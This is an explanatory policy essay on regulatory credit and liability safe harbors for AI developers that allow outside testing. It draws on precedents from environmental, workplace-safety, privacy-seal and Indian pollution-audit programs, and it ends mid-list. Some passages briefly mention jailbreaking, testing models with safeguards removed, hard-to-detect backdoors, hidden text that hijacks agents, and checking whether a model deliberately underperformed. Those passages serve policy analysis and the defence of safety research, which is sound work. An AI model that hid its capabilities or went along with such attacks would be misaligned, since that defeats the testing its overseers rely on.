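# Regulatory credit and liability safe harbors as rewards for AI developers who open their models to outside testing

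## What developers are offered, and what access they give in return

Companies that develop general-purpose AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, largely decide for themselves which outsiders may examine those models, how closely and for how long. Some laws and proposals try to influence that decision by rewarding developers that allow outside testing or auditing. The reward may be regulatory credit, which is favorable treatment by a regulator in return for a voluntary step, such as an easier way to prove compliance or a lighter fine. It may also be a liability safe harbor, a rule that protects a developer in lawsuits over harm if it has met a stated condition. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which companies sign voluntarily, offers regulatory credit. SB 813, a 2025 California bill, proposed a legal defense for developers that obtained a private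 certificate. No study has yet measured whether such rewards make AI developers more open, so the case for them rests on the wording of the rules, experience in other industries and argument.

The outsiders do different jobs. Independent researchers, mostly at universities and nonprofits, look for flaws on their own initiative. An independent external evaluator is a qualified person or body that tests a model for risks, usually by arrangement with the developer and often before release. The research organizations METR and Apollo Research do this work, as does the British government's AI Security Institute. An auditor checks whether a developer's controls, processes or models meet a stated standard, and may do so without testing the model.

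### Why a developer may refuse

The most obvious reason developers limit access is the work involved. Staff have to set up the testers' accounts, negotiate the contract and answer questions, and Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) point out in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that the employees who know how to do this may have no time for it. A long test also conflicts with the release schedule. If the developer keeps changing the model during testing, the findings may describe a different version from the one the public gets.

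Access can also lead to leaks. Outsiders who see how a safety filter works also learn how to get around it. A skilled tester can work out parts of a model's architecture from its log-probabilities, which are the probabilities it assigns to each possible next piece of text. An evaluator who works for several rival companies may unintentionally carry know-how from one to the next. Charnock and colleagues think developers can contain most of this with methods that other industries already use, such as expiring accounts, confidentiality agreements, reading rooms on the company's premises, and interfaces that let a tester analyze a model without holding a copy of it. They are probably right about leaks and staff time, which a company can budget for.

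Bad publicity is harder to contain, because a thorough test may well find something embarrassing. Stanford HAI's policy brief *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* attributes companies' reluctance to allow outside testing to "fear of exposing flaws in their products". This is the view of researchers who want more access, and companies would probably describe their motives differently, but they have a clear incentive to avoid such exposure.

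Findings can also end up in court. In an American civil suit, each side can demand the other's relevant documents before trial, a process called discovery, and a confidentiality agreement with an evaluator does not generally keep a report out of it. A claimant who finds a warning in the files can argue that the company knew of the danger. *The 6D Effect*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes how documented warnings make a company much more likely to be held liable, so much that one email can change its behavior, and how companies respond by keeping talk of risk out of permanent media. A forum post is weak evidence of the effect's size, but the direction is not controversial. The effect has a limit, because a company that never looks for dangers may have to explain to a jury why a careful company would not have looked.

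Outside testing also has benefits. Outsiders catch problems that internal teams miss, and customers and governments have more reason to believe a safety claim that somebody else has checked. So far these benefits have not made openness the norm. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman et al., 2025) scored 13 developers on 100 indicators of what they disclose, and the average was about 40, down from 58 in 2024. The fall is partly due to changes in the indicators and the addition of new companies, but most companies scored in both years did worse. Only some of the developers let third-party evaluators assess models before release. Wan and colleagues suggest that the largest companies want to avoid a very low score but have little reason to seek a high one. Regulatory credit is meant to give developers a reason to be more open.

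### Grades of access

"Access" can mean anything from a free account to a desk inside the company. Charnock and colleagues divide it into what testers can do with the model, what the developer tells them about it, and how long they have. The table lists levels of access roughly in order of depth.

| Access | What the outsider can do | Who gets it |
|---|---|---|
| Public queries | Use the released product, with its filters and usage rules | Anyone, including researchers |
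| Early versions, or versions with safeguards removed | Query the model before release, with filters off or without the training that makes it refuse | Selected evaluators |
| Visible reasoning | Read the raw chain of thought, the working text a model writes before its answer | Some evaluators |
| Partial internals ("grey-box") | See log-probabilities and filter responses; retrain the model on one's own data | Few outsiders, case by case |
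| Full internals ("white-box") | Inspect and alter the model's internal state; retrain it in any way | Anyone, for models with published weights; hardly anyone otherwise |
| Company documents | Read training-data records, internal test results, governance files; interview staff | Auditors, and evaluators in part |

Each step lets testers learn something the earlier steps don't. When a released model declines to explain how to culture a pathogen, the tester can't tell whether it is unable or unwilling, but can find out by testing a version without refusals. The chain of thought can show whether a model that failed a test was trying. Log-probabilities help testers measure rare behavior. If a model would give a dangerous answer once in ten thousand tries, a tester who samples a few hundred answers will probably never see it, but can estimate the rate directly from the probabilities. With full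 internals, testers can change the model's internal state directly instead of its prompts, and experiments on openly published models have brought out harmful abilities that questioning missed.

Access to documents lets an outsider check the developer's account of itself. At the lowest level of access, the developer only attests that something is true. OpenAI, for instance, attested to METR that METR's findings on a model did not contradict OpenAI's own results. At the highest level, the outsider reads full internal reports and transcripts. Charnock and colleagues argue that one kind of access cannot replace another. Some hidden flaws, such as backdoors, are very hard to find by questioning the model, even for someone who has the entire training dataset. A tester with only a week will not get through a long file of documents.

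They combine these parts into three levels. Access Level 1 lets testers question the model, including versions without safeguards, and see its chain of thought. It also gives them basic information and at least 20 business days. Level 2 adds partial access to the model's internals and detailed descriptions of the developer's own tests, and Level 3 adds full access to the internals and comprehensive documents. They match the levels to the EU code's requirement of "appropriate" access, treating Level 1 as the minimum. This is their own interpretation, based on public information about what companies do.

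Practice in 2025 often fell short of even Level 1, mostly because evaluators had too little time. The evaluators of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a week or less. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025), a comparison of eight developers that draws heavily on the companies' survey answers, gives a longest period of two to three weeks for OpenAI's GPT-5 and three to five weeks for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. xAI reported more than five weeks, which is hard to reconcile with the view of Charnock and colleagues that no company appears to have gone beyond 20 business days. xAI did not name its evaluators, so outsiders cannot check its figure. OpenAI, xAI and the Chinese developer Z.ai all reported giving evaluators a model without refusal training. The comparison lists no external testing for Meta, DeepSeek or Alibaba.

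Control over the results varied as much as depth. OpenAI and xAI let evaluators publish only after company review, except for tests the evaluators ran on their own after release. OpenAI also had the final say over which excerpts appeared in its own safety report. At Google DeepMind, outside testers handed over their data, and the company's experts rated the severity of the testers' findings. A developer can truthfully claim "independent external testing" under any of these arrangements, which is a problem for any law that gives credit for such testing.

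Ordinary researchers get much less. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Supporting External Safety Research* (2025) describes an Anthropic program that gives safety researchers about $1,000 in free credits under the company's standard usage policies. It also describes one exception, in which Anthropic gave employee-level access to a researcher from the nonprofit Redwood Research.

Auditors would need the most access. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) call for access to model internals, training processes, records of how a company allocates computing power, governance files and staff, in proportion to the confidence the audit is meant to provide. They define four levels of assurance, place the best current practice at the lowest, and consider the top two not yet feasible. Even the best outside checks of early 2026 therefore relied heavily on what companies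 chose to disclose.

### Two things called a safe harbor

A safe harbor is a rule that protects someone from liability if they meet certain conditions. In debates about AI testing, the term has two uses. A liability safe harbor protects the developer from claims by people its model has harmed. A researcher safe harbor protects outside testers from the developer, which might otherwise sue them or close their accounts. The developer gives up its own claims under a researcher safe harbor, but under a liability safe harbor, injured people lose some or all of theirs, even though they had no say in the agreement between the developer and the state.

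The best-known plan for protecting testers is *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024). Red teaming means attacking a system to find its weaknesses. The paper argues that companies' terms of service forbid what safety researchers need to do, such as tricking a model into producing banned content. It reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, the startup Inflection and the image generator Midjourney had all suspended accounts used for public-interest research. Midjourney repeatedly suspended an artist who was documenting how closely its images copied existing work. The paper keeps most of the other cases anonymous, and its sample includes only researchers who went ahead despite the terms, so nobody knows how many gave up beforehand.

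The proposal has a legal part and a technical part. In the legal part, a developer promises not to sue anyone who does research in good faith and follows its disclosure policy. This promise matters because, in the United States, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act allows civil suits over unauthorized access to a computer, and Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act forbids breaking the technical locks on copyrighted works. In the technical part, the developer promises to make reasonable efforts not to penalize researchers' accounts, to have applications for access reviewed independently, to provide an appeals process, and to reinstate anyone it has wrongly suspended. Universities or other trusted bodies could vet researchers on the developer's behalf, and would be responsible for misuse under their accounts.

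In exchange, researchers must test only the systems in scope, stay away from other people's data, report flaws promptly, and keep the details confidential for an agreed period, usually 90 days. Whether a researcher acted in good faith is judged afterwards, and the company must not be the only judge. Longpre and colleagues objected that Meta's and Anthropic's policies reserved that decision to the companies themselves. Even if every company made the promise, it could not rule out criminal charges. It also covers only publicly released models, so it would make the shallowest level of access safer to use but would not give researchers deeper access.

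The call has had patchy results. OpenAI extended its safe harbor to academic research on model safety after reading an early draft, though the scope stayed ambiguous. Mozilla's *External researcher access to closed foundation models* (2024) repeated the call. The same year, the US Copyright Office rejected a petition to exempt AI researchers from Section 1201, but its reasoning helped them somewhat. According to the Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *A Partial Win for AI Red Teaming from the Copyright Office*, the office concluded that using jailbreak prompts, opening new accounts after a ban and evading rate limits do not break that law in the first place. This account comes from advocates who took part in the case, and they concede that the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act remains a risk.

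In January 2026, HackerOne (2026), a company that connects organizations with outside security testers, published a standard safe harbor for AI research, which came closest to the original plan. Organizations that adopt it promise not to sue, to waive conflicting terms of service to a limited extent, and to support researchers if a third party brings a claim. According to HackerOne's *Safe Harbor*, a guide for its customers, an organization may not decide alone what counts as good faith or withdraw protection retroactively. But customers must opt in to the AI version, whereas HackerOne's older safe harbor for conventional security research is on by default. Adopting the AI version also does not expand the list of systems that researchers may test. The announcement did not name any adopters or include a separate promise about account suspensions.

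Large developers have mostly set their own terms for outside testing. CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research* reported that OpenAI selects outside testers by application and assigns them work at its discretion, in some cases as little as five to ten hours a year. In March 2026, OpenAI began paying the public for reports of some safety problems that are not security bugs, such as hidden text that hijacks an AI agent at least half the time (OpenAI, 2026). The program excludes jailbreaks, the main subject of the 2024 proposal, though OpenAI occasionally runs private campaigns for them.

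Brundage and colleagues favor similar protection for auditors, because a small audit firm might otherwise turn down the riskiest systems for fear of a lawsuit. They want the protection to be narrow enough to avoid a "liability gap" in which neither developer nor auditor is liable for harm within the audit's scope.

### How much a legal reward is worth

Lawmakers can reward a developer in several legal forms. From strongest to weakest, they run roughly like this:

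1. Immunity. The court throws the claim out, ideally at the start, so the developer saves most of its legal fees as well as the damages.
2. Affirmative defense. This is a fact that defeats the claim if the defendant proves it, even when the claimant's case is otherwise made out. The burden of proof lies with the developer, which may have to go through much of a lawsuit before it can discharge it.
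3. Rebuttable presumption. The court takes something as true, for instance that the developer used reasonable care, until the other side brings enough evidence against it. A presumption that gives way to modest evidence does little; one that only overwhelming evidence can defeat comes close to a defense.
4. Evidence a court may weigh. The judge or jury hears that the developer passed an outside check and gives the fact whatever weight seems right. Courts will often hear such evidence anyway, so a statute that allows it may add very little.
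5. Easier proof of compliance. A regulator accepts the check as a sign that the developer meets a legal duty.
6. Lower fines. The regulator finds a breach, and goes easier on the amount because the developer cooperated.

The last two protect a developer against regulators but not against private lawsuits. A company that worries more about regulators than about private claimants might well prefer them to a presumption. A defense that covers only a few kinds of claim can be worth less than a presumption that covers all of them.

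An invented example shows why the form of legal protection matters. Suppose a developer faces a 5% chance each year of a $400 million lawsuit, and a 50% chance of losing it. Its expected loss is 0.05 × $400 million × 0.5, or $10 million a year. Suppose also that an affirmative defense cuts the chance of losing to 5%, a weak presumption cuts it to 45%, and a mere right to present evidence cuts it to 48%. A shallow check, made up of a questionnaire and a few days of querying the model as a member of the public would, costs $0.3 million. Deep access costs $3 million in staff time, security and delay.

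| Form of credit | Odds of losing | Expected saving | Net gain, shallow check | Net gain, deep access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Affirmative defense | 5% | $9.0M | $8.7M | $6.0M |
| Weak presumption | 45% | $1.0M | $0.7M | –$2.0M |
| Evidence only | 48% | $0.4M | $0.1M | –$2.6M |

In every row, the shallow check leaves the developer $2.7 million better off than deep access, which is the difference in cost. If the law gives the same credit for both, a developer that counts only money will choose the shallow check, however large the credit. A larger credit only means the public gives up more for box-ticking, where a developer meets the form of a check at the least cost and the check reveals little about risk. Brundage and colleagues warn specifically that giving developers a broad shield in exchange for shallow audits by unqualified auditors would leave nearly everyone worse off.

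Deep access is worth choosing only if it earns over $2.7 million more credit than a shallow check. If a law gave the evidence rule for a shallow check, offering the defense for deep access would meet that threshold, with a gap of $8.6 million, but offering the weak presumption would not, with a gap of $0.6 million. With these numbers, each percentage point off the chance of losing is worth $0.2 million, so deep access has to lower that chance by over 13.5 points more than a shallow check does. If a shallow check earns nothing, the alternative is no check at all, and deep access must earn back its full $3 million cost.

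Damaging findings increase the extra credit a developer needs for deep access to be worthwhile. If F is the expected cost of findings that deep access turns up, that a shallow check would have missed, and that later reach a court, the extra credit must exceed $2.7 million plus F. Suppose there is a 30% chance that deep testing documents a serious flaw which the developer does not fix in time, and that a claimant holding the report wins 80% of the time, whether or not the developer has the presumption. Under the weak presumption, F is then $20 million × 0.3 × (0.80 – 0.45), or $2.1 million, so the extra credit must exceed $4.8 million.

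The effect of an affirmative defense depends on its terms. If the defense holds whatever the testers found, F is zero, deep access nets $6 million, and the developer can ignore the report. If the developer forfeits the defense by ignoring a known flaw, F is $4.5 million and deep access nets $1.5 million. Deep access is then still worthwhile if nothing cheaper earns the defense, and the developer has a reason to fix what the testers find.

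The calculations so far leave out the value of fixing problems. Suppose repairs after a deep test cut the yearly chance of a lawsuit from 5% to 4%. With no credit, that saves the developer $2 million a year. With the unconditional defense, it saves $0.2 million, because the defense already removes most of the loss that the repairs would have prevented.

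## Before AI: programs that rewarded firms for accepting outside checks

The cost-and-credit arithmetic implies that a developer will buy the cheapest check that earns the reward. Regulators in other fields have offered firms similar bargains since at least 1982, but researchers know fairly little about how firms responded. Toffel and Short (2007) noted in *Coming Clean...and Cleaning Up?* that few such voluntary programs had been rigorously evaluated. The best evidence about outside checkers comes from factories in India that had to accept audits and got no reward for it. Economists changed who chose and paid the auditors there.

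### Smaller fines and fewer inspections

In 1995 the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) launched its Audit Policy, which reduces or eliminates fines for companies that find violations in their own operations, promptly report and correct them, and take steps to prevent more. The EPA waives the "gravity-based" part of the penalty, which reflects the seriousness of the offense, and offers a loose assurance that it won't refer the case for criminal prosecution. Repeat violations don't qualify, nor do violations that caused serious harm or may have put public health or the environment in imminent and substantial danger. The policy doesn't require an outside auditor, so the agency relies on what the company finds and reports.

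Nearly 3,500 facilities disclosed violations between 1997 and 2003, and the EPA presented the policy's record as a success. Pfaff and Sanchirico (2004), in *Big Field, Small Potatoes*, compared the disclosed violations with those the EPA had found through ordinary enforcement. The typical disclosed violation was relatively minor, more likely to be a reporting failure and less likely to involve emissions. *Corporate Self-Policing and the Environment* compares all 551 companies that used the policy between October 1998 and September 2000 with a random sample of 551 companies that had not used it but had broken environmental law in the same period. The result was similar, and the companies that came forward tended to be large.

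There are both innocent and self-interested explanations for why companies reported mostly minor violations under the EPA's policy. The policy excludes the most dangerous violations, and a company that audits itself may have fewer big problems to report. But a company that found both a missing form and an illegal discharge had much more reason to report the form, because the policy waived only part of the EPA's fine. The company would still have to pay for new equipment and any lawsuit from a neighbor.

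Toffel and Short also used Clean Air Act records to study what happened to facilities after they disclosed. Their 2007 draft found that regulators reduced scrutiny of the disclosing facilities, especially those with clean records, and that the facilities' compliance improved. *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up* (Toffel and Short, 2008) also reported fewer abnormal toxic events, but only at facilities whose records were already clean. In the published article, Toffel and Short (2011) concluded that the disclosers had deserved their lighter treatment.

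Facilities chose whether to disclose, so companies that were already about to clean up may have been the most likely to come forward. Toffel and Short note that friendlier inspectors might also have recorded fewer violations, though the drop in toxic events is harder to explain by friendlier inspections.

The EPA never promised fewer inspections. Officially, it still decided when to inspect, though it acknowledged that a facility known to audit itself might be a lower priority. The paper *Self-Policing and Targeted Enforcement* cites a separate 2007 study by Stafford, which also found that disclosure made later inspections less likely. For a company with only small violations to disclose, the lower chance of inspection may have been worth more than the waived fine.

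The agency also used threats, inviting small steel mills to report their violations before it and the states stepped up inspections of the industry. Short and Toffel found in other work that facilities were more likely to disclose after a recent inspection, a prosecution or a targeted campaign, but *Corporate Self-Policing and the Environment* reports no evidence that inspections and enforcement increased use of the policy. In *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic*, Short and Toffel (2010) found that companies with poor records were much less likely to keep their promises to police themselves, and concluded that self-regulation could not replace ordinary enforcement. For AI, that would mean credit works best for developers with good records, which need it least.

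The Voluntary Protection Programs of the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which regulates workplace safety, began in 1982. They recognize worksites with exemplary safety systems and openly exempt them from routine inspections. By 2009 they covered more than 2,200 worksites and 800,000 workers, according to EHS Today's *OSHA to Evaluate VPP*. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, published its findings on the programs in *OSHA's Voluntary Protection Programs* (2009).

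The GAO reviewed the files of 30 member sites where workers had died between January 2003 and August 2008 and found no record of any action by the OSHA staff who ran the programs. From interviews with regional officials and separate inspection files, it learned of safety violations related to the deaths at some of the sites, including seven serious violations at one. Some sites had kept the "exemplary" label after they no longer deserved it. OSHA had no policy requiring staff to document what they did after a death, and its national office did not review the regions' work.

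The figure of 30 sites out of more than 2,200 has no comparison group, so it doesn't show that members were more dangerous than other workplaces. An earlier GAO report, from 2004, was more favorable, but the passage that EHS Today's *VPPPA Supports GAO Recommendations for VPP* (2009) quotes in the programs' favor relies on what employers and workers at nine sites told the investigators. The GAO also said in 2004 that OSHA lacked the data to judge how well its voluntary programs worked. Sites with fewer than 100 workers rose from 28% of the membership in 2003 to 39% in 2008, as Insurance Journal's *OSHA Voluntary Workplace Safety Program Needs Oversight, Says Study* (2009) reported.

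In response, OSHA's acting head ordered regional offices in August 2009 to make changes (Barab, 2009, *Improving Administration of the Voluntary Protection Programs*). OSHA staff ran the programs and member sites did not pay their wages, so a conflict of interest can't be the main reason for the lax oversight. Once staff had admitted a site, no routine required them to review it again.

### Privacy seals

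American regulators relied on private certifiers for online privacy. The Children's Online Privacy Protection Act (COPPA) limits what information websites may collect from children. Private organizations run programs with guidelines approved by the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), and a site that follows those guidelines counts as complying with the commission's rule. TRUSTe, a San Francisco company, ran one of these programs. It also certified websites' general privacy practices and their participation in a data-transfer agreement between the United States and the European Union. Certified sites could display its seal. Of the older programs, this arrangement comes closest to proposals for private AI certifiers.

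In *Certifications and Site Trustworthiness*, Benjamin Edelman, a researcher at Harvard, compared TRUSTe's list of certified sites with ratings from SiteAdvisor for more than 500,000 leading websites. SiteAdvisor's robots downloaded files to look for spyware and entered single-use email addresses into forms to see whether spam followed. By that measure, 5.4% of TRUSTe-certified sites were untrustworthy, more than twice the rate among sites without the seal. The difference remained when he looked only at complex commercial sites (Edelman 2011, *Adverse Selection in Online 'Trust' Certifications and Search Results*) and when he controlled for popularity (Edelman 2006).

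Edelman's explanation is adverse selection, in which an offer mainly attracts the people it suits least. An honest site gains little from a seal because its visitors already trust it, while a dubious site gains a lot. If the certifier checks little, the dubious site can easily get the seal. Edelman does not claim that certification made any site worse. BBBOnline, a rival seal with somewhat stricter requirements, did not show the same pattern in Edelman's *Adverse Selection in Online “Trust” Certifications*. Websites applied for both seals voluntarily, so the difference seems to come from how hard it was to qualify.

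TRUSTe (2006) disputed the study. It said that 12% of applicants never earned certification, that every certified site had to change something first, and that two companies Edelman had criticized no longer held its seal. Edelman disclosed that he sat on SiteAdvisor's advisory board. SiteAdvisor was measuring spam and spyware, while TRUSTe was certifying privacy practices, and a site can have a truthful privacy policy that tells users they will get a great deal of email. But a visitor who saw the seal would hardly have expected that, so the seal was a poor filter. It was not a mark of fraud, since almost 95% of certified sites passed SiteAdvisor's tests.

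TRUSTe told the public that it rechecked every certified company each year. Winston & Strawn's *Seal Program TRUSTe Settles FTC Charges* (2014) describes this review as including a check for material changes to the company's privacy policy. According to the FTC's complaint, TRUSTe skipped the annual review more than 1,000 times between 2006 and 2013. It also let clients describe it as a nonprofit after it became a for-profit business in 2008. The FTC announced in November 2014 that TRUSTe had agreed to settle the charges, and FTC (2015) records the final order.

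TRUSTe paid $200,000 and admitted no wrongdoing, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Regulators say Web privacy firm Truste deceived consumers* (2014). That is less than $200 for each missed review, probably not much more than a review would have cost. The settlement's reporting requirement may be more useful. TRUSTe had to send the FTC a detailed filing every year on how it rechecked companies under the children's program, according to EPIC's *FTC Fines TRUSTe, Privacy Certification Company* (2014). The complaint covered all of TRUSTe's programs, so its total doesn't show how many of the missed reviews concerned children's sites. Still, reviews lapsed for seven years at a company whose certificates carried legal weight before the FTC stepped in.

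### Ohio's legal defense

Ohio offers businesses a liability safe harbor that requires no outside check. Since November 2018, Ohio Revised Code's *Chapter 1354* has given companies an affirmative defense in lawsuits over data breaches. To qualify, a business must create, maintain and comply with a written cybersecurity program that reasonably conforms to a recognized industry framework. *Promoting Better Cybersecurity*, an analysis of the act, counts ten such frameworks. The act sets no minimum security standard for other businesses and does not penalize those that ignore it.

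The defense covers only tort claims, which are claims for wrongful harm such as negligence or invasion of privacy. A customer can still sue for breach of contract or under another statute. KMK Law's *Ohio's Data Protection Act* notes that the statutory defense doesn't apply in those cases, though a good security program may help persuade the court.

Because nobody certifies the program in advance, the first serious examination comes after a breach, when the company has to prove in court that it followed its own plan. That check could be demanding, since the claimants' lawyers have every reason to look for gaps and can request internal documents. But it applies only to companies that suffer a breach and end up in court, so a business with detailed written policies and poor security can go for years without anyone finding out.

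Few courts have ruled on the defense, so its strength is uncertain. One online edition of the Ohio Revised Code (2018) lists two cases from 2025 as related to the section: *Giddings v. CBIZ Benefits & Insurance Services*, in a federal court in northern Ohio, and *Gales v. Ohio Lottery Commission*, in the state's Court of Claims. The listing does not show that a company won either case by using the defense. Court records are also a poor way to judge whether the act has made Ohio companies more secure, since a company whose program works has no breach to litigate.

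### Gujarat: changing who chooses and pays the auditor

Gujarat is one of India's most industrialized and most polluted states. In 1996 its High Court ordered plants with high pollution potential to submit a yearly environmental audit. Each plant hires and pays a private audit firm, which visits for about a day in each of three seasons, measures pollutants in the wastewater and chimney gases, and sends its report to the plant and the state regulator, the Gujarat Pollution Control Board.

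The court had foreseen the conflict of interest. Audit teams had to renew their certificates every two years and could take at most 15 plants a year, and a firm could audit the same plant for no more than three years in a row. The regulator could revoke auditors' certificates for inaccurate reports. A plant that filed no audit risked being closed and losing its water and electricity.

The requirement for third-party pollution audits didn't work. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) found that the regulator, the auditors and the plants all considered the reports unreliable. Plants said they could buy a report for $200 to $300, and the average price they reported paying was about $480. An honest audit of a typical textile plant, with sampling and laboratory work, cost about $800, so some auditors can't have been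 taking all the measurements. The regulator gave the reports only a cursory review because it did not believe them, and industry groups went to court to have the requirement abolished, arguing that the regulator ignored the results.

Together with the regulator, the economists ran an experiment on 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat, the state's two largest cities. They randomly chose about half of the plants for a reformed system, which ran through the audit years 2009 and 2010. The other plants went on hiring their own auditors. The reform had four parts:

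1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept it.
2. The auditor got a flat fee of about $900 from a central pool, whatever the report contained. The fee covered the cost of the work and a modest profit.
3. Staff from independent engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks, at the same spot and without warning. Auditors knew the odds but not the dates.
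4. In the second year, the fee depended on accuracy. The half of auditors whose readings came closest to the repeat measurements got about $1,050 per audit, the next quarter $800 and the least accurate quarter $700.

Late in the second year the colleges also made surprise visits to a sample of the ordinary plants, so the researchers could compare the auditors' figures with independent ones in both groups. About six months after the final audits, a separate survey measured pollution at 408 plants.

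Under the ordinary system, auditors reported that only 7% of plants exceeded the legal limit for airborne dust, but repeat measurements showed that 59% did. Auditors placed 73% of plants between 75% and 100% of the limit, when only 19% belonged there. Reporting very low or very high pollution might attract attention, so a figure just under the limit was the safest one to invent.

| Measure | Ordinary audits | Reformed audits |
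|---|---|---|
| Dust readings that auditors placed just under the limit | 73% | 39% |
| Dust readings that repeat checks placed there | 19% | 14% |
| Readings of all pollutants falsely reported as within the limit | about 29% | about 5% |
| How far auditors' figures fell below the repeat checks, in standard deviations | 0.30 | about 0.09 |

The reform removed nearly 70% of the auditors' underreporting and cut false reports of compliance by about 80%. The first figure is based on standard deviations, a measure of how widely readings vary, so that pollutants with different units can be compared. Some cheating continued, since auditors in the reformed group still reported far too many dust readings just under the limit.

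The same audit firms reported differently under the two systems. In the second year, 15 of the 34 firms worked for both groups of plants at once. When Duflo and colleagues compared each firm's reports across the two groups, those for the reformed group were 18 percentage points less likely to show compliance. Honest firms moving into the better-paid work can't explain this difference, because firms that told the truth at one plant were misreporting at another. The within-firm estimate for the size of the gap between reports and repeat checks was in the same direction but less certain.

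Pollution also fell, with average concentrations 0.21 standard deviations lower in the reformed group in the final survey. Nearly all of the reduction was in wastewater, with no significant change in air pollution. The share of readings within the legal limit rose by less than three percentage points, which could be chance. Most of the improvement came from the dirtiest plants because, once the reports were accurate, only the worst polluters had much to fear from the regulator. It threatened to close a plant or ordered its power cut off in less than 10% of cases when the plant was slightly over the limit, but in more than 70% when the plant exceeded the limit more than tenfold.

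The pollution result is less certain than the result about false reports. A few ordinary plants with very high readings account for part of the difference, and when the researchers capped extreme readings, the effect shrank to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations. They argue that the high readings were genuine because those plants had long records of violations.

The experiment can't show which of the four changes mattered most, because every reformed plant got all of them. Reported pollution jumped by about a quarter of a standard deviation at the start of the second year, when pay for accuracy began, which suggests that the bonus had its own effect. Auditors who had recently been checked at an ordinary plant also became more accurate at ordinary plants, as if they had realized that anyone could be checked next. Duflo and colleagues think that the parts depend on one another. With no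 risk of a second measurement, an auditor could take the higher fee and keep inventing numbers. With second measurements but no random assignment, a reputation for leniency would still win customers. Random assignment does little good if the fee doesn't cover the laboratory work.

The trial lasted only two years, and the checkers might have begun to collude with the auditors if it had run longer. About 30% of plants in each group filed no audit, and the dirtiest ordinary plants seem to have been especially likely not to file. The researchers estimated that the reform cost roughly $1,300 per plant and brought benefits of $7,300, but they call these numbers far from definitive. They also warn that the findings may not apply to other industries or countries.

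### Factories, websites and AI developers

Auditors in Gujarat reported honestly under a system in which clients could not choose or dismiss them, the fee covered the work, there was a real chance of a second measurement, and the regulator sometimes cut off a plant's power. The American programs lacked one or more of these conditions. OSHA's staff had no client to please, but nobody checked their follow-up. TRUSTe's clients chose and paid it, and it skipped reviews for years before the FTC acted.

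Who pays for an outside check affects its results, though other factors matter too. Duflo and colleagues cite a comparison by Strobl and Xia of two credit rating agencies that rated the same companies, one paid by the companies and the other by investors. Their ratings differed more where the company-paid agency plausibly had more business at stake. In the Los Angeles garment industry, clothing brands monitored the factories that supplied them. Toffel and Short summarize two studies of this monitoring. Esbenshade found that it was erratic and often ignored the government's guidelines, even though the brands and their monitors carried out more than 10,000 audits in 1998, ten times the number of state and federal inspections. Weil found fewer and milder minimum-wage violations at monitored factories, so inconsistent checks by customers, whose interests differed from the factories', seem to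 have done some good.

AI developers are in much the same position as Gujarat's factories under the ordinary system. They choose their evaluators and can decline to invite them back, and some also review what evaluators publish. An evaluator that wants access to the next model therefore has a reason to soften its findings about the current one. Gujarat's auditors were underpaid, while AI evaluators mostly lack time, and an evaluator with a week can't do a month's testing, whoever pays. A central fund for AI evaluators would copy only half of Gujarat's reform, because the developer would still decide how deep the access went and when it ended.

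Other parts of the Gujarat reform are harder to copy for AI. The auditors there measured well-defined substances against legal limits, and a second team could repeat the measurement ten days later with the same equipment. Tests for dangerous capabilities have no agreed limit, and their results depend on how skillfully and how long the testers prompt the model, so two honest teams may disagree. The developer may also have changed the model before a second team arrives. Repeat checks would be possible only if developers kept frozen copies of the versions they submitted for testing, along with the testers' records, so that another group could rerun a sample of the work.

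Gujarat had dozens of audit firms and hundreds of plants, enough to assign auditors by lottery. Only a handful of organizations can test the most advanced AI models, and each developer's systems take time to learn. Duflo and colleagues expect a similar problem in financial auditing, where an auditor must first learn the client's books, and suggest assigning auditors for longer than a year. They also think that auditors in a market with few firms have more reason to protect their reputations, but doubt, given recent American history, that reputation is enough without oversight. California's rules for AI auditors are one attempt to provide that oversight.

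Websites resemble AI developers less. TRUSTe sold seals to large numbers of little-known sites, and few people noticed whether it had checked them. A certificate for a leading AI model would get more attention from journalists and rival laboratories, who might expose an obvious failure sooner. Adverse selection is still a danger, because a certificate that is easy to get and has legal value is most useful to the developers with the most to hide.

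The audits in Gujarat were compulsory, while most of the credit offered to AI developers is for voluntary steps. The experiment shows how a government can get honest reports from auditors, but not how it can persuade companies to let them in. Auditors are more likely to report damaging findings when the company can't choose them, their work may be rechecked, and they report to a regulator with the power to punish. A voluntary program with all of these features would need to offer developers considerably more than one without them to attract as many applicants.

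## From private regulators to the first AI laws with legal defenses, 2019 to 2025

Like Gujarat's rule that factories buy an audit, the best-known early plan for private oversight of AI companies relied on compulsion. *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (Clark and Hadfield 2020) proposed that governments license private organizations to regulate AI developers and require every developer to hire one. Jack Clark, then at OpenAI and later at Anthropic, and Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, released the plan in December 2019. They expanded it in *Regulatory Markets* (Hadfield and Clark 2023), which a law journal published in 2026.

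Hadfield and Clark's plan responds to two weaknesses they see in existing AI rules. First, lawmakers lack the technical knowledge to turn a word like "fair" or "robust" into something an engineer can measure. Canada's toy rules, by comparison, specify how fast a flame may travel across a doll's fabric. Second, governments have mostly left the technical work on AI to private standards bodies, whose committees consist largely of engineers from the companies that will use the standards. They object that these committees end up deciding political questions, such as what counts as discrimination, without answering to voters.

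### How a regulatory market would work

The proposal has five steps:

1. The government decides what outcome it wants. This may be a number, such as a maximum accident rate for self-driving cars, or a principle, such as public confidence in road safety.
2. Companies and nonprofits apply for licenses to act as private regulators. Each must show that its methods achieve the outcome.
3. Every company in the industry must sign a contract with a licensed regulator and pay for its services. It can compare regulators on price and efficiency, and it can switch.
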